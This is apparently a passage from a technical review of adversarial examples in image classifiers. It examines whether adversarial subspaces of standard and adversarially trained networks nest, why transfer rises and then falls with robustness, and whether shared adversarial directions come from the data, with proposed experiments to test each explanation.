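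| Trained at ε = 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 53.4 | 60.0 |

The strongly robust source did worse than the slightly robust one in every column. At an attack budget of 8/255, it also did worse than the standard source on all three services, but at 16/255 it did better on two and almost equally well on Baidu.

One possible explanation for the fall is that the attack fails on the strongly robust source itself. A perturbation that doesn't fool its own source is unlikely to fool another model, and such a failure would not be evidence about directions. This may matter on CIFAR-10, where an attack at 8/255 can be at most 1.74 long and the most robust sources were trained at ε = 1. The explanation is less convincing on ImageNet, where an attack at 16/255 can be nearly five times as long as the largest training budget. Measuring how often the attack fools its own source at each training budget would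 settle the question.

### Attacks on robust targets

Using robust networks as the targets gives something like the other row of the two-by-two table. Springer and colleagues attacked networks trained at ε = 3. Perturbations made on a standard network did not transfer to them, even though the perturbations were far larger than those the networks had been trained against. The success rate rose substantially as the source network became more robust.

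Zhang and colleagues report success rates for transferred attacks between VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10. When the target was trained at ε = 0.05, perturbations from a standard source succeeded 22.5% of the time, and those from a source trained at the same ε succeeded 69.6% of the time. When the target was trained at ε = 0.01, the rates were 51.3% and 77.0%.

Adversarial examples made on slightly robust models fool both standard and robust models, while those made on standard models mainly fool other standard models. A subset relation would produce this one-way pattern, but so did the two-line example in the previous section, where the overlap is symmetric and neither space contains the other.

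The gradients give some support to the symmetric reading. Zhang and colleagues measured the average cosine between the loss gradients of ResNet18 and VGG16 networks at the same images. It was 0.131 between a standard ResNet18 and an adversarially trained VGG16, and 0.139 between a slightly robust ResNet18 and a standard VGG16, so the alignment was about the same whichever architecture was the robust one. The measurement compares single gradients and uses mildly robust networks, so it can't exclude a one-way relation between whole learned spaces, but it gives no evidence of one.

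The figures also show that the gradients of any two networks overlap little. Two standard networks had an average cosine of 0.141, about eight times the typical value for unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions. Projecting one gradient onto the other would therefore keep only about 2% of its squared length. If a space learned across a dataset captures a much larger share, it does so by combining directions from many images.

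### Why success rises and then falls

Zhang and colleagues attribute the peak to two properties of the source that change in opposite directions as the training budget grows.

The first property is smoothness. A source network is smooth if its loss gradient changes little as the image changes. They measure this by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the sharpest curvature in any direction. On a rough source, the gradient near the image predicts the loss further away poorly, so the attack exploits fine detail that other networks don't have. On a smooth source, a direction that helps the attack near the image keeps helping across the whole perturbation budget.

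Adversarial training makes a network smoother. If an image sits at a minimum of the loss, the extra loss that an attacker can cause within ε is approximately

½ · σ · ε²,

where σ is that largest eigenvalue. A trainer who minimises the loss under attack therefore also pushes σ down, and the factor ε² makes the pressure stronger at larger budgets. In the measurements, most of the improvement came at small training budgets, after which there was little curvature left to remove.

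The second property is gradient similarity, the cosine between the source's gradient and the target's. It declined gradually as the training budget rose. The gain in smoothness outweighs this loss at small budgets, but at large budgets smoothness stops improving while similarity keeps falling, so transfer gets worse.

For attacks on a ResNet50 at 8/255, smoothness and similarity together account for 88.5% of the variation in success rates across the CIFAR-10 sources. As the attack budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255, the correlation of success with similarity fell from 0.912 to 0.759, while its correlation with smoothness rose from 0.540 to 0.753. That makes sense, because an attack with a small budget depends mostly on the gradient at the starting point, while one with a large budget depends mostly on how far from that point the gradient stays accurate. However, these are correlations across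 trained networks that also differ in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the transfer rate, but it gives little information about the actual rate. The bound subtracts a term proportional to √(2 − 2S), where S is the smallest gradient similarity at any image. If the target classifies at least one image with near certainty, the bound can be positive only if S exceeds about 0.5. The average similarities they measured between architectures were near 0.14. The theorem indicates the direction in which each property affects transfer, but the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

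Smoothness matters for the containment question because a robust source could outperform a standard one just by making good perturbations easier to find, without being sensitive to any extra directions. Adversarial training is one way to make a good source, but not always the best. Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which uses no adversarial images and trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a SAM source fooled VGG16 94.1% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the slightly robust source and 71.4% for the standard one. On ImageNette, SAM was better against VGG16 and DenseNet121 but worse against MobileNetV2 and Xception.

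A space learned on a SAM network could therefore serve as another control in tests of learned spaces. If it works as well against the standard model as V(r) does, then robustness did not make V(r) useful.

Ordinary training choices can matter more than robustness. CutMix is a data augmentation that pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels. Heavy use of it raised the CIFAR-10 source model's accuracy on clean images from 94.4% to 95.9%, but lowered the success rate of its attacks against VGG16 from 71.4% to 15.7%. All four augmentations that Zhang and colleagues tried lowered gradient similarity on CIFAR-10. If an experimenter trained s with CutMix and r without it, or took both from public collections without checking how they were trained, the difference between V(s) and V(r) could come from the augmentation.

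Vision transformers may be an example of this. They have a reputation as poor sources for transferred attacks, and they are usually trained with strong augmentation. Zhang and colleagues compared the standard ViT-B/16 with a version trained using SAM and no such augmentation. The SAM version was less accurate (80.2% against 84.5%), but its attacks transferred better to all six networks they tested, by 11 to 32 percentage points. The two models also differed in other ways, including pre-training on a larger dataset, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of SAM. But it suggests that attacks from standard transformers transfer poorly partly because of how those models are trained.

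### What the peak means for nesting

The simplest version of the subset claim would be a chain. Write V(ε) for the space learned on a model trained at budget ε. If each increase in robustness only added directions, then

V(0) ⊆ V(0.1) ⊆ V(1) ⊆ V(5),

and a perfect restricted attack on a standard model could never become less successful along the chain. Transfer does become less successful. It is tempting to conclude that the chain breaks somewhere between slight and strong robustness.

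That conclusion would be premature, because a transferred perturbation is the one that best fools the source model, and that model may have other sensitivities that take up the perturbation budget.

Suppose a standard model is sensitive only to direction a, and its boundary is 0.3 away along a. Two robust models are sensitive to both a and a perpendicular direction b, so the learned space of each is the plane of a and b. The attack budget is 0.5. At some image, the slightly robust model is equally sensitive to both directions, so an attack on it moves the image 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35 along a, which is enough to fool the standard model. The strongly robust model is twice as sensitive to b as to a, so an attack on it moves the image only 0.5/√5 ≈ 0.22 along a, and the transfer fails. Yet both planes fully contain the standard model's space, and a cross-attack would succeed from either one by putting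 the whole budget into a.

The peak is therefore compatible with nesting, but it is equally compatible with strongly robust models having lost directions. Springer and colleagues suspect something closer to the second explanation, that beyond some level of robustness a network stops using many of the patterns that standard networks rely on. If they are right, V(5) might not contain V(0) even if V(0.1) nearly does. Whether Liu and Canu's claim holds would then depend on how robust their robust model was.

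A cross-attack could separate the two explanations. It would attack the same standard model inside spaces of equal dimension, each learned for a model trained with a budget of 0, 0.1, 1 or 5. If the attack's success rate stays level while transfer falls as the budget grows, the strongly robust models still have the useful directions but give them less weight. If the success rate falls too, and better starting points for the search don't restore it, directions are missing from the larger-budget spaces. They might be missing only because other directions filled a space of fixed dimension. Repeating the comparison with more directions would test this.

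Transfer results do give more modest support. When a perturbation from a robust model fools a standard model, it is an adversarial example for the standard model even though it was computed without using that model. At a budget of 16/255, perturbations from slightly robust ImageNette models fooled standard models on 95.7% to 98.8% of images across four architectures. However, each perturbation could point in any direction in image space, so the result doesn't show that a hundred shared directions would be enough.

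### Counting directions around one image

Other research counts the independent directions that fool a model at a single image. If robust models have fewer of these directions, their adversarial spaces would seem too small to contain the adversarial directions of standard models.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* counts these directions with the gradient aligned adversarial subspace method (GAAS). Let g be the gradient of the loss at the image, and suppose that raising the loss by γ is enough to cause an error. A perturbation of ℓ2 length ε whose cosine with g is α raises the loss by about ε · α · ‖g‖. It therefore works if

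α ≥ γ / (ε‖g‖).

The task is to find as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible that all satisfy this condition. For any set of perpendicular directions, the squared cosines with g add up to at most 1. If there are k directions, each with a cosine of at least α, then kα² ≤ 1, so k can't exceed 1/α². One can reach this limit by tilting the directions so that each has the same cosine with g. Rounded down, and capped by the number of pixels, the count is

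k = (ε‖g‖ / γ)².

The right γ is unknown, so the method tries several values. It runs the network on the perturbations that each value yields and keeps the set in which the most perturbations cause an error.

The main experiment used two fully connected networks for MNIST and perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 5. On average, 44.28 perpendicular directions fooled the source network, and 24.87 of them also fooled the second network, which is where the often-quoted figure of about 25 dimensions comes from. For the most vulnerable images, more than 200 directions fooled the source network. Random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by the directions fooled the source network 99% of the time and the second network 89% of the time.

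With two convolutional networks, the method found 15.18 directions, but only 2.24 transferred. Random perturbations from the span still fooled the second network 63% of the time. This can happen because GAAS tilts its directions until each is only just aligned enough to cause an error. If the second network's boundary is a little further away, most of them can fail to reach it. So a low count of transferring directions doesn't imply that the networks have little in common.

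The perturbations in this experiment are also large for MNIST. For a logistic regression model on the same digits, moving an image about 4 units towards the nearest digit of another class was enough to change the model's prediction. At a length of 5, some perturbations may noticeably change a digit.

### Why local counts and learned spaces can disagree

For a linear classifier with its boundary at distance m, the formula becomes k = (ε/m)². At ε = 5, a boundary at distance 1 gives 25 directions, one at distance 2 gives 6, and one at distance 4 gives 1. In all three cases, the classifier is sensitive to the same single direction w. Each of the 25 directions has just enough of a component along w to reach the boundary.

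The count therefore mainly measures how close the boundary is relative to the budget, and moving the boundary 41% further away halves the count. Any method that makes a model more robust by moving its boundary away will lower the count, even if the model's sensitive directions don't change.

Unlike dimension counts, learned spaces measure how much the useful directions vary from image to image. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. For example, a standard model might have one direction w that fools it on every image, and a boundary so close that the count is 25 everywhere. A robust model's images might fall into ten groups, each with its own direction perpendicular to the others, and its boundary might be so far away that the count is 1. The standard model's learned space would then have one dimension, and the robust model's would have ten. If w is one of the ten directions,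 V(r) contains V(s), even though the robust model has far fewer adversarial dimensions around each image.

This example is hypothetical, but it fits the earlier MNIST result, in which only the standard models' perturbations fit into a small subspace. A robust model may have few adversarial directions at each image but many different ones across the dataset.

A fairer local comparison would scale each model's perturbation budget to the distance to its own decision boundary. Linear classifiers would then have equal dimension counts, so any remaining difference would come from curvature. To compare variety across images, the experimenter could count the principal components needed to recover, say, 90% of the gradients' squared length. Nesting constrains this component count, at least roughly, but not the local dimension count.

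### A defence that reduces the dimension

*Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training improves Adversarial Robustness* (Panda and Roy, 2019) shows the apparent conflict with nesting most clearly. Its defence multiplies each training image by a noise pattern and adjusts both the pattern and the network's weights to lower the loss. It reuses the same small set of patterns, typically 64, for every batch, so the patterns come to reflect the whole dataset. At test time, it multiplies every image by the average pattern.

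Panda and Roy write that this reduces the dimension of the space of adversarial examples globally, citing the notion of dimension in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. If they meant the dimension of a learned space, the reduction would be evidence against nesting for their model, because a space can't contain one of higher dimension. If they meant directions around individual images, we would expect a reduction from any defence that moves the boundary away, and V(r) could still contain V(s).

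Panda and Roy's model is also a doubtful substitute for a robust one. On CIFAR-10, noise learning alone raised a ResNet18's accuracy under FGSM from 50.6% to 62.5% at 8/255, and from 44.9% to 51.6% at 16/255. But a network can resist a single-step attack like FGSM and still be easy to fool with PGD. Panda and Roy also combine their method with PGD-based adversarial training, and report that this extends robustness beyond the budget used in training. Comparing that combined model with one that had only the adversarial training would better test whether models with fewer local dimensions also have a smaller learned space.

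### Boundaries that lie close together

Counting directions at a fixed budget mixes distance with direction. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* measures distance separately, by moving an input in a straight line until each of two models changes its answer and recording the distance between the two points where the answers change. The line points towards an adversarial example, the nearest real data point of another class, or a random input that the model puts in another class. The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, trained on MNIST and on a set of Android apps labelled as malware or harmless.

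For most pairs of models and all three types of line, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary. A perturbation that goes a modest distance past one model's boundary will therefore usually cross the other's too. This explains transfer without reference to shared subspaces, and it holds even in directions that no attacker would choose.

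Between the decision boundaries of two MNIST networks, the average gap in the adversarial direction was 0.32. It grew to 0.63 when the second network was adversarially trained. Crossing the standard network's boundary took an average perturbation of 1.64, so about 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 should be enough to fool the trained network too, which is less than half the budget of 5. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* concludes that adversarial training hardly moved the boundary and mainly degraded the gradients used by direct attacks.

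That would be close to example containment, but only because the defended model was barely more robust than the standard one. The finding comes from an early form of adversarial training and doesn't carry over to the ImageNet networks trained at ε = 3, which perturbations from a standard source model failed to fool. In models like those, the boundary has moved a long way along the adversarial directions of standard models and much less along others. Measuring the gap separately along directions from V(s) and from V(r) would show how uneven that movement is. If the boundary had moved equally far in every direction, the robust model's lower vulnerability inside V(s) would only mean that attacks need a larger perturbation budget.

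## Deciding whether the shared directions come from the data

Liu and Canu draw a causal conclusion from their two findings, that the data distribution is the underlying cause of adversarial examples. Their abstract doesn't spell out the reasoning, but it probably runs like this:

1. Adversarial directions learned on one model also fool other models.
2. Adversarial training doesn't remove the standard model's directions, because the robust model's space still contains them.
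3. Directions that survive a change of weights and training method must come from something the models share.
4. The models share a data distribution, so the directions come from it.

Even if both findings hold, they don't show that the shared directions come from the data distribution, because models trained on CIFAR-10 usually have much more in common. They often have the same 50,000 training images, similar convolutional layers and the same task of predicting labels. Any of these could produce shared directions.

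Liu and Canu also mention that earlier work associates adversarial directions with low-density regions, where few real images lie. This association doesn't settle whether the directions come from the data. In a region with no images, the data provide little evidence about the right label, so the classifier's output there depends heavily on its architecture and training.

### Brittle features that help classification

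The best evidence for a data-based cause comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for each image,

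average of min { y · f(x + δ) : δ allowed } > 0.

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. An example would be a faint texture slightly more common in pictures of dogs. It helps a classifier on clean images, but an attacker can erase it or replace it with another class's texture. Standard training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

To test whether adversarial perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. A picture that still clearly looked like a dog to a person might carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones.

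| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new network scored far higher, even though every training image had a label that looked wrong to a person. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also predicts the labels of clean images.

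The 43.7% is the more convincing figure. With random wrong labels, a small perturbation can also add a weak trace of a robust feature, and a network could learn from that. When every dog is labeled "cat", the robust features of dogs are strongly associated with the wrong label, so a network that relied on them would do badly on clean images.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) had reached a similar view in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* They studied directions shared across a dataset, which are closer to a learned adversarial space. For each class, they moved images to the nearest decision boundary and measured how the boundary curved there. They averaged these measurements over many images and extracted the directions of strongest curvature. Then they varied one direction at a time and recorded the class scores.

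The score curves had much the same shape for different images. On a CIFAR-10 network, adding or subtracting one pattern of scattered gash-like marks changed the prediction from bird to frog. The network also used these directions to classify clean images, so suppressing its response to them would reduce its accuracy. But Jetley and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the simplistic way that networks respond along the directions, which depends on the networks as well as the data.

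Ilyas and colleagues found that architecture also matters. They trained five architectures on the images whose wrong class depended on the true class, which had been perturbed using a ResNet-50. The better an architecture then did on clean images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a standard network with that architecture. This supports the idea that transfer comes from shared non-robust features. It also means that architectures trained on identical images differ in how well they learn those features.

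In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who proposed the feature account, reject the claim that adversarial examples are purely a result of the dataset. They suggest that only certain architectures may be able to learn some useful but brittle features. Liu and Canu's conclusion is therefore stronger than theirs.

### What the data can guarantee

For simple models, one can prove that the training data alone force a shared direction. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, consider all linear classifiers that separate two classes without error. One of them, with weight vector w\*, has the largest margin, meaning that it keeps the greatest distance from the nearest training image. Standard theory gives

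w\* = Σ αi yi xi, with every αi ≥ 0 and Σ αi yi = 0.

Take any other separating classifier, with weights w, offset b and margin γ. Its inner product with w\* is

⟨w, w\*⟩ = Σ αi yi (⟨w, xi⟩ + b) ≥ γ · Σ αi > 0.

Moving a positive image along −w\* therefore lowers its score under every separating classifier, and moving it far enough makes them all misclassify it. The direction depends only on the training images.

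The result extends to two linear classifiers trained on independent samples of n images from one distribution. Charles and colleagues assume that the weights have length at most B, the images have length at most R, the two training runs are independent, and each classifier scores all but a share ρ of its own images correctly by at least 1. With high probability, one direction then works on both classifiers for at least

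(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

images from each sample.

This guarantee has little bearing on small perturbations, because Charles and colleagues call a direction adversarial if a step of any length along it changes the classifier's answer. Suppose n is 50,000, ρ is 10% and the images are the size of CIFAR-10's, so R is about 55. The bound is then positive only if B is below about 1.5. At that B, an image with a score of 1 is at least 0.67 from the boundary, so the theorem is informative only for linear classifiers that are already fairly robust, withstanding an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on 90% of their training images.

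Among neural networks, the proof covers those with two layers, rectified linear units and no negative weights in the last layer. A single direction is adversarial at every image of one class for all such networks that classify the training set correctly. That direction is also adversarial for linear classifiers, but a direction that is adversarial for linear classifiers is not necessarily adversarial for the networks. So one-way transfer can arise from a difference in model complexity, without adversarial training.

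*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* includes a more direct test. It uses the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST, a direction that can be computed without training any model. Shifting each digit by an ℓ2 distance of 4 along this direction cut accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The shift is large enough to leave a faint ghost digit in some images. Still, a direction computed from the data alone works on all three models, though much less well on the most accurate one.

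Differences between class averages would be a useful control for Liu and Canu's claim. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, these differences span at most nine dimensions. If V(s) and V(r) overlapped mainly in that space, the data would be the obvious explanation.

### Why the features nest the other way

The feature account supports a data-based cause but creates a problem for the subset claim. A standard model uses both robust and non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as preventing a model from learning useful but non-robust combinations of features. If the training succeeds completely, the robust model's features are a subset of the standard model's. Liu and Canu claim the reverse for adversarial spaces, with the standard model's space contained in the robust model's.

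Both can be true, because a direction that a model responds to isn't necessarily one that an attack-learning algorithm selects. Suppose an image has a robust feature a and a non-robust feature b, measured along perpendicular directions in pixel space. Each model answers "dog" when its score is positive:

standard score = a + 5b, robust score = a.

Suppose an image has a = 0.4 and b = 0.01, and the attack budget is 0.5. The best attack on the standard model reduces b by 0.49 and a by only 0.10, because reducing b lowers the score five times as much as reducing a by the same amount. The best attack on the robust model reduces only a, by the full 0.5.

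| | Standard score | Robust score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| After the attack on the standard model | −2.10 | 0.30 |
| After the attack on the robust model | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The attack on the robust model fools both models because both use a. The attack on the standard model mainly changes b, which the robust model doesn't use. The earlier two-line example had the same asymmetry, and here too neither model's line contains the other's. The feature account explains why the standard model's boundary is closer, and it predicts the asymmetry even though the features nest in the opposite direction.

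V(s) can also be a literal subset of V(r). Real networks respond differently at different images, and adversarial training rarely removes every non-robust feature. Suppose the robust model still relies on b for a few unusual images. A greedy algorithm would first learn a, then add b to fool those images, so V(r) would be the whole plane. On the standard model, the algorithm could stop after finding one direction that fools every image. V(s) would then lie inside V(r), even though the robust model uses no feature that the standard model lacks.

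An experimenter can separate selection from response by measuring how much each model's scores change after a small step along each learned direction. Under the feature account, both models should respond along V(r), but the robust model should respond much less than the standard one along V(s). If the robust model responded as strongly as the standard one along V(s), those directions would be hard to describe as features that adversarial training removed.

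That description is already too simple in Ilyas and colleagues' own theory. They analyse two classes with bell-shaped distributions, means +μ and −μ, and a common covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the images vary in each direction. The standard classifier's weights are Σ⁻¹μ, so it relies heavily on directions in which images vary little. Robust training replaces Σ with

½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² ),

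where I is the identity matrix and λ shrinks as the training budget grows.

For example, let μ = (1, 0.2), with a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. The standard weights are (1, 20). With λ = 4, the robust weights are about (0.69, 0.66). Robust training makes the second coordinate far less important without removing it. The two weight vectors are about 43° apart, so here too, neither of the lines along them contains the other, even though both classifiers come from the same distribution.

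Robust and non-robust features may also be less separate than in these examples. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, changing a dog's overall appearance would also change its nose, which would help attacks on robust models transfer to standard ones. V(r) would then capture some of the standard model's non-robust directions.

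The feature account therefore makes it plausible that the standard model's directions come from the data. It does not make it likely that V(r) contains those directions, and showing that they come from the data would not establish this either.

### The same data without transfer

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* also describes a task on which a linear and a quadratic classifier for the digits 3 and 7 learn from the same data and both remain vulnerable, but attacks don't transfer between them. On the ordinary images, by contrast, more than 60% of adversarial examples transfer, and both classifiers are over 98% accurate.

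The experiment then adds an artifact to two central pixels, which have opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The product of the two pixels predicts the label perfectly, but a linear model can't compute a product, so it doesn't use the artifact. The quadratic model does, so an attacker can fool it by tampering with the signs of the two pixels. This doesn't affect the linear model, and the linear model's adversarial examples no longer fool the quadratic one. An attacker has to combine the two perturbations to fool both models.

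Both sets of directions come from real patterns in the data, but the type of model determines which pattern an attack can exploit. The task is artificial, and we don't know whether ordinary photographs contain anything like it, but it does refute the claim that models trained on the same distribution must share their adversarial directions.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found perturbations that don't transfer even between networks with the same architecture. He attacked a ResNet18, f, while using ten others, f1 to f10, trained from different random weights. For a target class t, his attack minimises

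L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fi, x + δ, y).

The second term keeps the other ten networks on the correct answer. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet18.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success on f | Success on the new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

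He also repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on relabelled ℓ∞ PGD examples classified 23.7% of clean images correctly, but one trained on his examples got only 2.5% right. His perturbations fooled f without containing anything useful for classification.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that such "bugs" exist. They point out that a new network learns nothing from the perturbations that fail to transfer, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

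Liu and Canu's conclusion has a selection problem, because directions that work across a dataset and across models are unlikely to include weaknesses specific to one image or one network. Even if all the shared directions came from the data, that would not explain adversarial examples in general.

In Nakkiran's other example, each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.9. Yet when a ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The distribution has no inherently fragile direction, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrongly labelled images in the training sample.

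### Later work on features, bugs and superposition

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimate how many ordinary adversarial examples are bugs. They train four more networks with the same architecture as the attacked one and measure how much the perturbation changes the group's average output. They then divide this change by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the perturbation has changed what the other networks recognise. An example counts as a bug if the value is near 0, because the perturbation has barely changed the group's output.

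On CIFAR-10, a sizable share of successful attacks on a standard network exploited bugs at small budgets, while attacks at larger budgets mostly manipulated data features. Adversarial training protected against both, and attackers needed a budget of about 32/255 to manipulate data features substantially in the robust network. The same two models might therefore appear to share few directions at a small budget and many at a large one.

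Under the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those made with Nakkiran's method went back to the original label. But Crawford and colleagues' measure can't isolate the data as a cause. All five networks have the same architecture, so a weakness of that architecture would also transfer between them and count as a data feature.

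A reproduction by Crawford and colleagues also weakens another argument for a data-based cause. Ilyas and colleagues had used a robust network to rebuild the training images so that they contained mainly robust features, and ordinary training on these images gave substantial robustness. In the reproduction, the same training gave only 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features.

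*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the feature account to medical data. Other studies question how useful such features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether they still help when a network learns in other ways than by predicting labels. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises that paper as finding that they do not, and that they are shortcuts specific to supervised training. If so, the training objective is another common cause that Liu and Canu's inference leaves out. *Natural Jammers* also identifies unaltered test images on which robust models outperform standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the standard models, though such features can still be useful on average.

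Another explanation for adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions for different concepts then overlap, so changing one disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that this may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient to cause them but not necessary.

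Stevinson and colleagues first study a small linear network that compresses its input with a matrix W and then scores each class j with a vector w(j). The perturbation that best moves an input from class j to class k is proportional to

Wᵀ( w(k) − w(j) ).

PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula for the best perturbation, with an average cosine of 0.97 for 6 classes compressed into 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Correlations in the data influenced how each network arranged its classes, and the transfer rate between networks rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements became more alike. The data therefore affect which directions are shared, but the network's limited width creates the overlap that makes those directions adversarial. Image classifiers with a similar bottleneck also showed the predicted structure, but they have no simple formula for the best perturbation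 to check against.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

To find out what the shared directions depend on, an experimenter can hold the data fixed while varying the architecture and training, then do the reverse. The earlier controls for dimension and random seeds apply here too.

| Comparison | Expected overlap if the distribution matters most | Expected overlap if architecture and training matter most |
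|---|---|---|
| Different architectures and training methods, same images | High | Low |
| Same architecture and training, separate halves of CIFAR-10 | High | High |
| Same architecture and training, photographs and house numbers | Low | High |

Comparing models trained on different halves of CIFAR-10 tests whether the overlap depends on the sample. If overlap is high between models trained on the same images but low between models trained on different halves, the particular training images matter more than the distribution. It would be best to test every architecture on every dataset, because the account of Stevinson and colleagues implies that architecture and dataset interact.

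High overlap could also reflect what photographs look like, rather than which features predict their labels. Training a network on the same images with shuffled labels would test this. No feature predicts shuffled labels better than chance, so any overlap between that network's learned space and V(s) can't come from features that predict the labels.

The relabelling experiment also works on a learned space. The experimenter perturbs training images using only directions in V(s), assigns them wrong labels by a fixed rule and trains a new network on the result. If that network classifies clean images well above chance, the space contains useful features. Repeating this with V(r) would show whether the robust model's space contains them too.

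Planting a feature in the data would test both whether the shared directions come from the data and whether the adversarial spaces are nested. Before training, the experimenter adds a faint pattern of ℓ2 length 0.1 to each image. Each of the ten classes has its own pattern, and the patterns are perpendicular to one another. An attacker can swap one pattern for another with a perturbation of length 0.14. A model trained adversarially against perturbations of length up to 0.5 should therefore learn to ignore the patterns, while a standard model should rely on them.

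The experimenter then projects the patterns onto V(s) and V(r). If V(s) captures most of their squared length and V(r) captures no more than a random space would, the standard model has adversarial directions that come from the data but lie outside the robust model's space. Liu and Canu would then be right that the data produce these directions but wrong that the robust model's space contains them. If V(r) captures the patterns as well as V(s) does, the result supports both parts of their claim.

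## Using the answer when building or judging a defence

A defender's response to Liu and Canu's claim should depend on which meaning of containment holds. Defenders don't need to plan for example containment, because it would hold only if adversarial training had failed to raise robust accuracy. Attack containment matters mainly to people who test or attack standard models, and span containment matters to people who train robust ones.

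### What each meaning implies for adversarial training

If only attack containment holds, V(r) gives a set of test directions for standard models. A tester learns the space once, then fits only the coefficients for each new model, perhaps 100 per image. The attack's success rate is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. A tester who has the model's gradients gains little, because an unrestricted PGD attack gives a tighter bound. The space is more useful to a tester who can only send queries, since fitting 100 coefficients takes far fewer queries than estimating a full gradient.

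Attackers would benefit in the same way. The RobustBench benchmark's software lets anyone load robust models by name, including a CIFAR-10 network with 59.53% robust accuracy. An attacker who can only query the target could learn V(r) on a published model and use the queries to find coefficients. We don't know how much better this would work than starting from an ordinary model.

The leaderboard models are probably not the best sources of perturbations to reuse without refitting, because they were trained against far larger perturbations than the slightly robust networks that transferred best. An attacker can train a slightly robust network at home, so withholding the published ones would offer little protection.

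If span containment holds, adversarial training has kept the standard model's adversarial directions but made larger perturbations necessary along them, and the learned space has gained further directions. Suppose a standard model responds only to direction a, and its boundary is 0.1 away. A robust linear model responds to both a and a perpendicular direction b, with its boundary 0.8 away along a and 0.6 away along b. The smallest perturbation that fools the robust model combines both directions and has length 0.48, so every attack limited to length 0.4 fails. The robust model has twice as many adversarial directions, but fooling it takes a perturbation almost five times as large.

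*Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* illustrates the flatter loss of its PGD-trained network, but for only one image. The paper's own training method flattened the loss further, so high values rarely occurred.

If the algorithm that fits V(s) stops early, some of the extra directions may already have worked on the standard model. Span containment therefore doesn't show that adversarial training created new weaknesses.

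### Robust accuracy measures cost, not the number of directions

Containment in either sense does not show that adversarial training fails, because robust accuracy depends on how far an attacker has to move an image. A model can have many adversarial directions and still be robust if they all require moving the image further than the attacker can, while a single direction that requires only a small change can ruin its robust accuracy.

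Counting adversarial directions can make a weak defence look strong. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) searched for up to 100 perpendicular adversarial perturbations around each of 500 images. On a standard Inception v3 network, 30% of the images had more than 50 such perturbations. On an adversarially trained version, at ℓ∞ budgets of 10 brightness steps or more, about 80% had no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient, and most of the rest had at least 90.

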